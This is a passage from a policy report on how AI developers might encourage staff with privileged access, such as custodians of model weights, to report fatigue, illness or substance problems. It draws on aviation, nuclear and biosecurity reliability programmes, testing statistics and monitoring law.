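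The information that did reach the centre also received a weak response. The centre knew about the first depression, but the waiver required no regular psychiatric assessment, and no psychiatrist or psychologist took part in the later renewals. Aviation doctors examined him instead and found nothing worrying. With closer follow-up, he might have had a specialist he knew and could call in December, though he might have hidden his symptoms from the specialist too.

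The Germanwings crash is useful here mainly as a record of how health information moved between people, since a planned killing is a poor model for an engineer with a fever. Colleagues saw nothing alarming on the 35 days the co-pilot flew in the months before the crash, partly because airline pilots may fly with the same person only a few times. A small infrastructure team that works together every day has a better chance of noticing a change.

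### When a report is worth making

The fear of reporting can be written as an inequality. A person who knows she is impaired will report it when

B > p × C

where B is the benefit she expects from reporting, p is the chance that she loses access as a result, and C is what losing it would cost her. B includes getting help and avoiding the blame for an accident. All three are her own estimates, and she may be wrong about each of them.

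Figures from American aviation show why it matters whether people fear a temporary or a permanent loss of clearance. The FAA initially refuses medical clearance to about 20% of pilots and air traffic controllers who report a mental health diagnosis, but permanently refuses only about 0.1%, according to an FAA committee finding cited in *Grote doorbraak voor mentale gezondheid van piloten* (2026), an article on the Dutch trade site Up in the Sky. The pilots' union says getting permission to fly on antidepressants can take more than a year.

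Suppose a pilot has 20 years of work left, and a temporary refusal would make her lose one of them. On average, she would then lose 0.02 years (about a week) to the risk of a permanent refusal and 0.2 years (about ten weeks) to the risk of a temporary one. On these assumptions, the risk of a temporary refusal is ten times as strong a reason to stay silent. Telling pilots that almost everyone eventually returns to flying would help only those who had overestimated the risk of a permanent refusal.

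The same inequality can be applied to AI staff, but this is reasoning and not data. Their costs may include:

- Equity: an engineer whose shares vest over four years may lose a large sum if a removal from sensitive work turns into a dismissal.
- Visas: a foreign worker on an American H-1B visa who loses her job generally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave.
- Status: colleagues will notice that a weight custodian has stopped approving requests, and may guess why.
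- A place on a project: someone who steps aside for two weeks may miss the most interesting part of a training run and find that her replacement has kept the job.

An engineer may fear that if she reports an impairment, losing her access will lead to losing her job. Suppose she values the benefit of reporting at $5,000 and expects to lose $500,000 if it goes badly. She will stay silent if she thinks the chance of that is more than 1%. No policy document can persuade her that the chance is 0.5% rather than 2%. If the company guarantees her pay and vesting while her access is removed, and this reduces her potential loss to $50,000, she will report at any chance below 10%. Reducing the potential loss is therefore likely to work better than assuring staff that the risk is small.

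Most of the benefit of self-reporting also goes to other people. If an exhausted custodian approves a fraudulent request and a thief copies the weights, the victims may be strangers, whose losses affect her decision to report only as far as she cares about them. If a company tried to correct this by punishing concealment, someone who hid a problem last week would have a strong reason to hide it again this week.

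Self-reporting also depends on how much staff risk by admitting a problem. Someone who says "I slept badly, please give this to Tom" risks very little. A rule designed for staff who slept badly will probably not get someone to say "I have been drinking before my shifts," because that admission may put everything at risk.

### The Netflix lawsuit

Staff also judge the risk of disclosure from what they see happen to others. Kevin Baillie, a former vice president at Eyeline Studios, Netflix's visual effects company, is suing over his dismissal in April 2026. *Netflix exec fired from $1.1 million job* (Jain, 2026) summarises the New York Post's report of his complaint. Baillie says he took ketamine under medical supervision in October and November 2022 to treat depression after his mother's death. He told colleagues about it in January 2026, during a "Vulnerability-Trust" exercise at a company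 retreat. In March an investigator allegedly questioned him as though he had used the drug recreationally. He claims a company lawyer confirmed that the ketamine therapy had "factored into the termination".

No court has ruled on these allegations. Baillie's claims include disability discrimination and lost severance pay, according to Entrepreneur's *This Netflix VP Confessed to Ketamine Therapy at a Company 'Trust' Retreat*. The complaint itself says the investigation also covered swearing and drinking, including a Guinness Baillie drank while standing on his head at the retreat. NDTV's *Netflix Executive Claims He Was Fired After Disclosing Prescribed Ketamine Use* reported that Netflix had not publicly responded, and the Entrepreneur article reported that Eyeline had not responded either.

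Even if Netflix wins, AI engineers who have read the headlines may now think disclosure is more dangerous. Baillie's treatment had ended more than three years before he mentioned it, so on his account it had no bearing on whether he was fit to work in 2026. A developer that wants to know about present impairment does not need exercises in which staff share their medical histories, and such exercises can give managers information they would be better off without.

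### Peer support, protected reporting and guaranteed pay

Peer support lets a worried employee talk to someone who does the same job and has no power over her career. Germany's Mayday Foundation has about 300 volunteers and helps 300 to 400 airline pilots a year. Project Wingman, which serves American Airlines pilots, takes three to five calls a day. It also accepts calls from relatives, colleagues and managers, who can raise a concern when the pilot has not noticed a problem.

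BEA could not obtain precise figures on how often pilots use such programmes or how well they work, partly because the programmes protect confidentiality by keeping few records. The Germanwings co-pilot had access to two of them, and the investigators found no sign that he had contacted either. The call numbers indicate some demand for peer support but do not measure whether it prevents accidents.

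Confidentiality would be harder to protect at an AI developer. If a company has six weight custodians, any custodian who volunteers as a peer supporter probably works with everyone who might call. Mayday serves crews from all German airlines, and AI developers could share a pool of supporters from several companies. The supporters would need strict rules against discussing technical work, since a caller describing a stressful training run might be talking to a rival's engineer.

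Protected reporting goes further by guaranteeing that an honest report will not harm the person's career. In the French survey, 54.0% of pilots said they would report their symptoms under a procedure with this guarantee. Fewer might actually do so, since it is easier to say this in a survey than to report symptoms. The other 46% did not say they would report, although some of them may have had nothing to report.

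A developer can promise an employee who reports her own impairment that she will keep her job, pay and claim to the role, and that the report will not appear in her performance review. This promise should not cover deliberate harm. The developer cannot promise that the report will leave her access unchanged, because the report is meant to move the task to someone who can do it more safely.

Aviation regulators have tried another kind of protection, letting pilots fly on certain antidepressants under medical supervision. BEA describes a study that compared 481 Australian holders of aviation medical certificates who were prescribed antidepressants between 1993 and 2004 with a matched group. The antidepressant group had 18 accidents and 113 lesser incidents, and the comparison group had 15 accidents and 131 lesser incidents. The researchers found no significant differences.

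Accidents were too rare for the study to prove that the groups were equally safe. A rough calculation that treats the counts as independent suggests the true accident rate on antidepressants could be from 40% lower to more than twice as high. Incidents were more common, so their range is narrower and more reassuring, from about a third lower to a tenth higher. The study supports allowing supervised treatment instead of banning it, especially when so many American callers planned to keep flying anyway. It covers people whom doctors had approved to fly, so it is not evidence for ignoring untreated depression.

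Staff have less to lose by reporting that they are unfit if their pay is guaranteed. EDF, the French electricity company, offers nuclear staff who become unfit another position on the same salary. Its doctors told the investigators that employees felt free to report sickness and fatigue. At SNCF, the French railway, an unfit driver may move to a lower-paid job and could in theory be dismissed. Company representatives admitted that staff were rather worried about their medical assessments.

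The contrast fits the inequality, but it comes from interviews with company representatives, not from counts of reports. Both companies were confident that they could detect an unfit employee, so confidence alone is not evidence that EDF's policy works better. The two workforces also differ in ways unrelated to pay.

An AI developer's pay guarantee would have to cover on-call bonuses and vesting as well as salary. It should start on the first day of a removal, because the American figures suggest that temporary refusals are about 200 times as common as permanent ones. Insurance that pays only for permanent unfitness, like the Germanwings policy, would not cover these temporary cases. Even a full guarantee would not replace the role's status or the pleasure of the work, both of which BEA thought mattered to pilots in addition to money.

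### The pilots' programme for substance dependence

Despite its name, the Human Intervention and Motivation Study (HIMS) is a treatment programme for American airline pilots with alcohol or drug dependence. Managers, fellow pilots, health professionals and the FAA work together to identify affected pilots, arrange their treatment and coordinate their return to work. The FAA funds the programme and ALPA runs it.

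HIMS changes the inequality by offering pilots with a substance dependence a route back to the cockpit, when they might otherwise expect to lose their careers. Colleagues and managers can also help identify these pilots, so the programme does not rely on self-reporting alone. BEA's account of HIMS gives no figures for relapse or safe return, so it is better evidence for the programme's design than for its results.

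An AI developer could copy the promise of a way back to work, but it would lack the regulator's power over whether the person can work elsewhere. A pilot who drops out of treatment may be unable to fly for any airline, whereas an engineer who finds the conditions too strict can join a competitor that may know nothing about the problem. Good results among pilots might therefore partly reflect how badly they want their licences back.

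A programme for dependence also leaves out many people who drink too much. About 40% of the pilots in the French survey scored high enough on a short screening questionnaire to suggest alcohol misuse, but only eight of the 1,220 were dependent. Most of the others would presumably not think a programme like HIMS was meant for them. They might accept a confidential conversation with a doctor, or a rule against drinking before on-call shifts.

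### Reform of the US rules for pilots

Congress is trying to make it easier for pilots to seek help. The Senate unanimously passed the John A. Hauser Mental Health in Aviation Act on 24 September 2026. The House of Representatives had passed its own version a year earlier, but the Senate amended the text, so the House must act again before the bill can reach the president. A search found no House vote since.

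According to AVweb's *Senate Passes Pilot Mental Health Bill*, the bill would give the FAA 18 months to update its medical rules and guidance. The agency would have two years to adopt the applicable recommendations of its 2024 expert committee or explain to Congress why it rejected them. The bill also authorises up to $15 million a year through fiscal 2028, partly to train more medical examiners and reduce the backlog of cases. A second bill, which the Senate passed at the same time, would require the FAA to publish clear guidance on which medicines pilots may take.

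The FAA has already shortened some waiting periods without new legislation. KSL's *Senate approves mental health legislation for pilots, air traffic controllers* reported in September that pilots could have to stop flying for three months after changing their antidepressant dose. Up in the Sky reports that under guidance of 18 November, pilots already permitted to take an antidepressant may return after 30 days of documented stability if they meet the other conditions. The wait after stopping antidepressants fell from 90 days to 60. The agency told reporters in September that most mental health conditions, if treated, do not disqualify a pilot.

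These changes are too recent to show whether pilots will report more. They do shorten the long wait for a decision that is usually favourable, and the committee's figures suggest that this wait is the larger burden on pilots who report. An AI developer could set a short deadline for its own decisions without legislation. It could also publish how many people it had temporarily removed and how many had returned, so that staff need not guess. With only a few dozen privileged staff, it would have to combine several years of figures, or pool them with other companies, to avoid identifying anyone.

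## Observation, testing and computer monitoring

When staff do not notice or admit that they are unfit for work, somebody else has to spot the problem. The table compares the main ways an AI developer could do this.

| Method | What it measures | How soon | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained supervisor | Changes in someone's usual speech, mood or work | Minutes, if they are in contact | People who work alone or from home |
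| Colleagues' reports | The same changes, seen more often | Minutes to months | Anything colleagues excuse or keep quiet about |
| Breath test | Alcohol in the body now | Minutes | Hangovers and every other cause |
| Urine drug test | Use of certain drugs in recent days or weeks | Usually a day or more | Fatigue, illness and drugs the laboratory doesn't look for |
| Short alertness test | Reaction time and lapses of attention | 3 to 10 minutes | Bad judgement in someone who reacts quickly |
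| Log analysis | Time spent working, and unusual actions | Seconds to days | Mistakes that look like routine commands |

### Supervisors and colleagues

A supervisor who knows an engineer well can look for changes in her behaviour, whatever their cause. Nuclear regulation relies on such observation as well as on laboratory tests. The contents of the NRC's *Part 26—Fitness for Duty Programs* list behavioural observation and training alongside drug and alcohol testing.

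Since a sleep-deprived person can often hold a sensible conversation, supervisors should probably learn to watch the work more than the person. Useful signs might include an engineer skipping a step in a checklist or repeating a question from ten minutes earlier. A supervisor working the same 90-hour week may miss these signs too.

Even when supervisors notice a problem, they may not act on it. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes Nidal Hasan, the US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. He had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and supervisors for years, yet every formal evaluation he received was positive. Removing an officer took a lot of work, the army wanted to keep its psychiatrists, and Hasan was about to move to another base. Exhaustion is very different from violent extremism, but a manager could have similar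 incentives to ignore it when a launch is days away and no one can replace the tired cluster administrator.

Colleagues see more than supervisors do, but requiring them to report concerns doesn't guarantee that they will. Bunn and Sagan also describe Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear plants before his arrest in Yemen over alleged links to al-Qaeda. He had called non-Muslim co-workers infidels and warned them about a coming holy war. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of his fellow union members reported him.

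Staff may be more willing to report a colleague if they expect the report to help her. NSABB, which advises the US government on the security of biological research, covered reporting in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009). Select agents are dangerous germs and toxins under special federal controls. The board expected most worrying behaviour to be temporary and to result from a personal matter, such as a bereavement or a divorce. It recommended telling staff what to report, to whom, and what protects both the reporter and the person reported. Junior staff also need to know whom to approach about somebody senior, which would matter at an AI developer whose executives can override controls.

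In a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, cited by Bunn and Sagan, 97% had already worried supervisors or co-workers, and their organisations had ignored the signs. Because the study included only saboteurs, it doesn't measure how many harmless employees worried their colleagues in the same way, so it can't be used to estimate how often a colleague's report would be right.

### Why a urine test shows past use

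Urine tests often detect metabolites, the substances the body produces as it breaks down a drug, rather than the drug itself. The metabolite that laboratories use to detect cannabis is not intoxicating. It is stored in body fat and leaves slowly, so traces can last for weeks. Urine also collects in the bladder over several hours, and drinking water dilutes it. The concentration of a drug in urine is therefore a poor guide to how much of it is affecting the brain. Breath alcohol is much more informative because it follows the level in the blood quite closely.

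Hair tests detect drug use over a longer period still, typically about three months. CLP's *Hair Drug Test Positivity Rises* (2026) reports that 19.1% of hair tests in the general US workforce were positive in 2025, according to the testing company Quest Diagnostics. Carrier Management gives a rate of 4.3% for urine tests across the combined workforce. The two groups of workers differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but part of the gap presumably comes from the longer period that hair tests cover rather than from more people being unfit on the day of the test.

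Carrier Management also notes that amphetamine results can include prescription medicines, so an engineer who takes a stimulant for attention deficit disorder as prescribed could test positive. Standard workplace panels generally don't include ketamine, and no drug test detects lack of sleep.

Random testing is also infrequent. NBAA's *DOT Drug and Alcohol Testing Rates Remain at Minimum Levels* (2025) gives 2026 minimum random testing rates of 25% for drugs and 10% for alcohol for American aviation staff in safety-sensitive jobs. At those rates, an air traffic controller can expect a random drug test about once every four years and a random alcohol test about once every ten. Testing this rarely may deter drug use, but it has almost no chance of catching someone on a particular shift when they are unfit for work.

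### Nuclear test results by reason for testing

Nuclear plants test people before granting them access, at random, and for cause, meaning after a trigger such as odd behaviour. NRC's *Summary of FFD Program Performance Reports for 2000* shows how much the reason for testing matters.

| Reason for test | Share positive | Positive results | Tests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| For cause | 15.6% | 138 | 883 |
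| Before access | 1.41% | 965 | 68,333 |
| Random | 0.39% | 204 | 51,955 |

These figures are more than 25 years old and should not be taken as current rates. Plants must still report their results to the regulator every year, and NRC's *Summary of Fitness for Duty Program Performance Reports for Calendar Year 2014* is a later source that also breaks the results down by reason. Anyone setting a policy should use the newest summary available.

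The older figures are still useful for comparing the reasons for testing. A for-cause test was about 40 times as likely to be positive as a random one, which suggests that the people who requested for-cause tests were noticing real signs. Random tests found more cases in total only because plants carried out nearly 60 times as many.

About five in six for-cause tests were negative. Some of those workers were probably fine, but others may have been exhausted or ill, which the test would not have shown. A negative urine test therefore doesn't establish that a confused engineer is fit to return to the console.

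### Short alertness tests

The psychomotor vigilance task measures alertness more directly. A person watches a screen for ten minutes and presses a button each time a counter appears, at unpredictable intervals of a few seconds. Software records the reaction times and counts lapses, usually defined as responses slower than half a second. An on-call engineer could more realistically take the three-minute version before restarting a training run.

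The task is very sensitive to lost sleep, and people improve little with practice, so they can take it repeatedly. But in one experiment described earlier, sleep loss raised the average reaction time by only 30 milliseconds, and two healthy, rested colleagues could easily differ by that much. A single cut-off would therefore flag some rested people who react slowly and pass some tired people who react quickly.

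Comparing each person's results with their own rested baseline solves most of this problem. It creates a smaller one, since people can make later tests easier to pass by responding slowly on purpose during the baseline tests. The developer would also have to choose how large a decline counts as a failure. That first threshold would be partly a guess, because laboratory studies link lapses to hours awake but not to errors such as mistyped commands on a cluster.

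A person can pass this test and still be unfit. Someone in a manic episode may react quickly while making reckless decisions, and a diabetic engineer whose blood sugar is normal during the test may be confused an hour later. The test is therefore most useful immediately before a sensitive action, as one check among several.

In the United States, a breath test for alcohol counts as a medical examination under disability law, so an employer needs a proper reason to make a current employee take one. A test of whether someone can do a job task generally doesn't count as a medical examination. A reaction-time test is somewhere between the two, and a developer should take legal advice before making it compulsory.

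### Access logs and working patterns

AI developers already collect much of the data they would need to monitor working patterns. A simple program could use alarm records to warn a duty lead that an engineer has answered four alarms since midnight, without estimating her mood or health.

Such a warning measures exposure to fatigue rather than impairment. The logs do not record whether an engineer slept after she closed her laptop or was up all night with a sick baby. They also omit work done on paper, in meetings or on a personal phone.

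Analysts could look for signs of impairment in the work itself, such as an unusual number of failed logins, reversed commands or alerts closed unread. Any of these might result from tiredness, but also from a difficult fault or a new tool, so monitoring software would need to compare work on similar tasks with similar tools. It would still miss a routine command typed in the wrong place.

Too many false alarms can make a monitoring system worse than useless. Bunn and Sagan describe how, in 2012, three protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, broke into Y-12, a nuclear weapons facility in Tennessee. They crossed four fences and set off several detectors, then hammered on the wall of a building full of weapons-grade uranium before anyone investigated. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking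 them.

### How often a flag is right

Even a fairly accurate method can flag more unimpaired people than impaired ones if few of the people it checks are impaired. Suppose that 20 of a company's 1,000 staff are impaired on a given day. A method catches 80% of them, which is 16 people, and misses the other four. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 who are not impaired, which is 49 people. Only 16 of the 65 people it flags, or about one in four, are impaired.

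Nobody has measured such rates at an AI developer, so these inputs are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic clear. The table applies the same accuracy to a group of 30 people with privileged access. Fractional values are averages over many days.

| Group | Impaired | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 staff, 2% impaired | 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
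| 30 staff, 2% impaired | 0.6 | 0.48 | 1.47 | 25% |
| 30 staff, 20% impaired | 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 80% |

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common impairment is among the people checked, not on the size of the group. If each person in a group of 30 had a 2% chance of being impaired on a given day, independently of the others, then on more than half of all days the group would include no one who was impaired, and every flag on those days would be false.

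The 20% row might describe an on-call team at the end of a two-week sprint. The same method is far more informative for such a team, which is a good reason to check people when they are likely to be tired instead of checking everyone all the time. For-cause testing at nuclear plants is more informative for the same reason.

False flags also accumulate. If the 30 people took a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on each of 250 working days a year, a member who was never impaired would average about 12 false flags a year. If each flag led to a formal investigation, the team would soon hate the programme. A flag should therefore lead at first to a mild response, such as a second look or a short postponement.

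A second test can clear most of the people flagged by mistake. If the 65 flagged people in the first example took another test of the same accuracy, and its errors were unrelated to those of the first, about 13 of the impaired people would fail again, along with two or three of the others. Roughly five in six of the remaining flags would be correct. But the two tests together would miss about seven of the 20 impaired people, up from four with one test. In practice the errors would often be related, because someone naturally slow to react would tend to fail both tests.

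### Bruce Ivins and the warnings nobody combined

The case of Bruce Ivins shows what can happen when people notice warning signs but don't share them. Ivins was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The FBI concluded that he alone had sent the letters containing anthrax spores that killed five people and made 17 others ill in 2001, but he was never tried. According to CBS News, he died in 2008 of an apparently deliberate overdose after learning that prosecutors planned to indict him.

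A federal judge authorised a review of his psychiatric history at the Justice Department's request, and the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel published its findings in 2011. An Associated Press report carried by CBS News and extracts from the findings posted on a blog by Lake (2012) indicate who held the warnings:

- Ivins knew his own psychiatric history but left it off his annual medical forms.
- Background investigators had inconsistent answers in front of them, but did not request his medical records.
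- Several clinicians who treated him before 2001 knew about his illness but not about his security clearance. They would have advised against the clearance.
- The psychiatrist who treated him from 2000 to 2008 recommended involuntary hospital treatment because he might kill himself or others. The same psychiatrist still thought he should have full access to anthrax.
- In his final months at the laboratory, many colleagues saw his condition getting worse, including a black eye from a drunken fall, and did not report it.

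In the Germanwings case, confidentiality rules discouraged doctors from warning the airline. Ivins had signed several waivers of his medical privacy, so the laboratory could have asked for his medical information. The panel also found that the laboratory did not routinely test civilian staff like him for drugs or alcohol. A test might have detected his drinking, but his colleagues had already seen its effects.

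The Washington Times (2011) reported that the panel recommended making clearance conditional on employees' consent to the release of their medical records. A private AI developer could not lawfully require this of most of its current American staff, and doing so would give them a reason to avoid doctors. Ivins's black eye is a better example for a developer, because a colleague could have reported it without knowing any diagnosis. Ivins was already under investigation by then, which may have contributed to his decline.

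The panel's belief in his guilt should be treated with caution. The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011) reported that the panel's chairman was a longtime FBI consultant, and that the FBI supplied the files and paid the panel's expenses. The members also knew what he was accused of when they read his records, which can make ordinary oddities look sinister. The forensic psychiatrist Annette Hanson warned that his distasteful traits might convince some readers that he was guilty.

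A National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from, and it disputed the FBI's claim that only Ivins had the skills to prepare them (KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011)). The committee still found the evidence consistent with the FBI's conclusion, and it was not asked to judge Ivins's guilt. PBS's *Secret Reports With Security Spotty Many Had Access to Anthrax* describes security reviews that found dozens of former employees still on the laboratory's personnel lists, so more people may have had access to the germs than investigators assumed.

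The communication failures matter whether or not Ivins sent the letters. According to the panel, a man whose psychiatrist considered him dangerous kept working with a lethal pathogen, and no one person had all the information about him.

### The biosecurity board's advice

Two years before the panel reported, the NSABB had considered whether every American laboratory handling select agents should have to run a formal reliability programme. These programmes can include psychological tests, drug screening, medical reviews and credit checks. The board judged a national requirement "unnecessary at this time", but said individual institutions should be free to set up their own programmes.

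The board's main reason was a lack of evidence that such checks identify dangerous insiders. Psychological tests can often detect major mental illness, but the board thought that using them to detect malicious intent would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. It called credit checks essentially meaningless for a workforce that ranges from graduate students to tenured professors. It also feared that heavy rules would drive talented scientists into other fields and isolate those who stayed, which might increase the risk.

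The board's case has weaknesses. It took the fact that fewer than 1% of applicants failed the federal security check as a sign that laboratories were already screening people well. The low failure rate could also mean that the check misses people. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) pointed out that people accused or convicted in several major terrorism and espionage cases had passed screening. The NSABB had also received no briefing on what the anthrax investigation had found about staff reliability. In 2012 the government took a middle course, publishing rules that require suitability assessments for people with access to the most dangerous agents.

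The argument about talent applies well to AI developers, since a skilled engineer can easily find another job. The argument about evidence applies less directly, because the board was asking about malicious insiders, who are rare and hide their intentions. Fatigue is far more common and has measurable effects, so it is a more promising target for monitoring. The board preferred to rely on engaged leaders and close-knit teams. Many of the people it consulted considered this the best defence, but their opinion was not based on an experiment.

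### Legal limits on monitoring

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as faces, voices or typing rhythm, except for medical or safety reasons. A tool that rated a weight custodian's sadness from her face on video calls would probably be illegal. The Act's explanatory text says that physical states such as fatigue and pain are not emotions, and mentions systems that detect tiredness in pilots and drivers. A camera that detects drooping eyelids is therefore probably outside the ban, though data-protection law still applies to it.

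The safety exception may not help a developer much. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it covers the protection of life and health, not property, and general monitoring of stress at work remains prohibited. A developer that wanted to infer custodians' emotions to protect its weights would have to argue that a stolen model could hurt people. American employers have to make a similarly indirect argument to show that a custodian poses a direct threat.

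In 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, published guidance on monitoring workers. Employers need a lawful basis and a clear purpose, must normally tell staff what they collect, and should choose the least intrusive method that works. They must assess the risks in advance when monitoring is likely to seriously affect people's rights. Workers expect more privacy at home, according to the guidance, and many on-call engineers answer alarms there. Counting an engineer's night-time alarms would be much easier to justify than watching them at home through a webcam.

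American federal law largely allows employers to monitor their own systems, although some states, including New York, require them to notify staff. A developer with offices in several countries might find it simplest to apply the stricter European approach everywhere.

### Trust and reporting

Monitoring can also discourage staff from making reports that a developer needs. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* warns that heavy surveillance may erode trust, increase stress and make people less willing to report concerns or errors. It recommends confidential reporting channels and managers who use standard criteria, with safeguards against discrimination. Its claims are cautious and draw partly on healthcare, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

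Studies that pool many experiments and surveys have generally found that electronic workplace monitoring slightly increases stress and does not clearly improve performance. In a survey for the UK Information Commissioner's Office published in 2023, 70% of people said they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive. None of this research directly measures whether monitoring makes an engineer less likely to admit that she is exhausted.

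How a company uses the data probably matters as much as how much it collects. Engineers may accept a count of their night-time alarms if they can start later the next morning because of it. If managers use the same count to decide who is slow or uncommitted, staff will have reason to silence alarms early or do some of their work where it isn't logged.

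## Medical assessment, temporary removal and return to work

When a supervisor or colleague raises a concern about an engineer, or a log gives cause for one, someone has to decide whether to suspend her permissions immediately, whether she needs to see a doctor, and when to restore her permissions. Two US nuclear programmes have made such decisions for decades. Both can demand more of their staff than a private company can, so an AI developer will be able to copy their procedures more easily than it can obtain their powers.

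### The Human Reliability Program

The US Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2004), a federal regulation (10 CFR Part 712), covers staff and contractors who have access to the most sensitive category of nuclear material, who work on, guard or transport nuclear explosives, or who know the weak points in the protection of shipments. Managers can nominate other posts whose holders could seriously damage national security, but they must first check whether tighter controls would make the nomination unnecessary, and adopt those controls if practicable. The same test would suit an AI developer, because yearly medical assessments are less necessary for engineers who can no longer copy model weights on their own.

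Everyone in the programme needs a high-level security clearance and must sign waivers that let officials collect and share information. Certification comes before the first day of sensitive work and lasts at most 12 months. Each renewal requires a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a check of the person's security file. Staff also take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year. The programme divides the work among several people:

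| Role | Main task | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Reviews behaviour each year and removes anyone they reasonably believe to be unreliable | Concerns, to the management official |
| Psychologist | Interviews each person yearly and gives a written test at least every third year | Results, only to the physician or medical director |
| Physician | Combines the medical and psychological findings | The assessment, to the medical director |
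| Medical director | Oversees the physician and psychologist | A recommendation, to the management official |
| Management official | Weighs all the findings and orders temporary removals | Unresolved cases, to the certifying official |
| Certifying official | Grants certification and reviews unresolved removals | A recommendation to revoke, to the site manager |

The employer must give the physician and psychologist a written analysis of the tasks in a person's job before they assess that person. This rule is worth copying, because a doctor who doesn't know what running a training cluster involves cannot judge whether someone is fit to do it.

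Medicine and management are not fully separated. A physician who finds that a certified person no longer qualifies must tell the management official at once and explain in writing within 24 hours. The rule does not limit that explanation to what the person can and cannot do at work.

A supervisor who temporarily removes a worker must stop her sensitive work, bar her from the areas that hold the material, even with an escort, and notify the management official within 24 hours. The worker must receive written notice within five business days. The regulation calls temporary removal "an interim, precautionary action". It is not a finding that she is unfit, and is not in itself a reason to cut her pay or benefits. However, the notice need not give reasons and the regulation sets no deadline for ending the removal, so an engineer could reasonably find the uncertainty worse than a clear answer.

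If the concern turns out to be unfounded, the management official has the employee reinstated. Otherwise the certifying official can reinstate her with medical restrictions, extend the removal while she completes treatment, or recommend that the site manager revoke her certification. People who return after treatment for alcohol or drug problems face unannounced tests for three years. Anyone who has been on sick leave for five or more consecutive days must see the medical staff in person before resuming normal duties.

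A person who loses her certification gets written reasons, although the manager may withhold parts that the law exempts from disclosure. She has 20 working days to ask the manager to reconsider or to request a hearing before an administrative judge. At the hearing, she can bring a lawyer at her own expense and question witnesses. To win, she must show that the decision was clearly erroneous or that extraordinary circumstances justify recertification, and the judge must resolve any doubt against her. Either side can then ask a senior department official for a final review.

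The judge is not allowed to consider evidence that she has recovered since the manager's decision. That makes some sense in an appeal about whether the manager was right, but it would be a bad rule for impairment, which is often temporary. An AI developer should let someone ask for a new assessment whenever their condition has materially changed.

Two other requirements would transfer badly. Certified staff must immediately tell the medical team about any condition that needs medication or treatment. A private employer generally cannot demand this of all its current American staff. The programme excludes anyone who has taken a hallucinogen in the past five years. Its definition contains no stated exception for prescriptions, so on a plain reading a course of medical ketamine could disqualify someone long after its effects had worn off.

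### The military's Personnel Reliability Program

The US military's Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) covers people who handle nuclear weapons or the systems that control them. It divides their posts into critical and controlled positions. People in critical positions generally have both access and the technical knowledge to misuse it.

The commander usually judges reliability. *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014) quotes an Air Force colonel who describes certifying officials as constantly assessing their people, under standards that apply on and off duty. A commander may well know his staff better than a visiting doctor does, but this arrangement gives one superior power over a person's daily work, career and certification, which the Energy Department divides among more people.

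The PRP now has two main levels of removal. Suspension takes someone off nuclear duties while the commander looks into a concern, and decertification ends their certification. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) lists six grounds that make decertification or disqualification mandatory. They include dealing in illegal drugs, failing treatment for an alcohol disorder, and ever having used a drug that could cause flashbacks. They also include the certifying official's loss of confidence in the person's reliability, which could cover almost anything. An older U.S. Air Force rule allowed senior officers to reverse a permanent decertification unless it was for drug abuse or alcohol dependency.

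The Department of the Navy's *SECNAVINST 5510.35C* (2016) abolished an intermediate grade called temporary decertification and changed the timetable for suspensions. By then some staff had come to see reporting a health problem as a risk to their careers, and the Air Force had announced its own changes to the programme in 2014. Whatever the Navy's reasons, the word "decertification" could discourage staff from reporting a minor problem, such as a bad back that would keep them off duty for a fortnight. We found no figures on whether staff reported problems more readily after the changes.

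According to Pentagon counts, roughly 3% to 5% of people in the programme permanently lost their certification each year from 1975 to 1990. At 4%, a group of 30 AI staff with privileged access would lose about one person a year. The rate was lower in the late 1980s than at the start of the decade, but drug use in the armed forces had also fallen. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* cites surveys showing a drop from 27% to about 14% by 1985. The lower removal rate might therefore reflect a change in the workforce rather than in how strictly commanders applied the rules. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5210.42* (2015) contains a format for annual status reports, but searches found no recent published totals.

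### Whether the programmes prevent harm

Searches found no study comparing incidents among people in either programme with those among similar people outside it. The number of removals is a poor substitute because it includes people who would never have caused harm and leaves out dangerous people the programme missed.

A clean safety record would not show that the programme works either. Suppose a programme covers 10,000 people for 20 years without a catastrophe, and that without it each person would have had a one-in-a-million chance of causing one each year. Over those 200,000 person-years, the expected number of catastrophes without the programme would have been only 0.2, with an 82% chance of none. Nuclear sites also have locks, guards and two-person rules, any of which might be the reason for a clean record.

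The missing evidence includes how often certified staff make serious errors, how many of the people removed were really unfit, and what happened to them afterwards. Ordinary errors are common enough to study, so an AI developer could learn more by counting reversed commands and near misses than by waiting for a disaster. Until someone collects such evidence, the case for copying either programme is that its procedures seem sensible. That is a reasonable basis for removing someone temporarily on full pay, but a much weaker one for ending their career.

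### A custodian starts a sedating medicine

Suppose Maya is one of six custodians of model weights at an AI developer. On Monday her doctor prescribes a sedating medicine to take every night for nerve pain. On Tuesday morning she is due to copy a set of weights to new storage.

She tells the duty lead on Monday afternoon that from Tuesday she will not be fit to work alone on the weights. She does not say why, and he does not ask. She also tells an occupational physician at an outside clinic about the medicine. The company encourages custodians to do this but does not require it.

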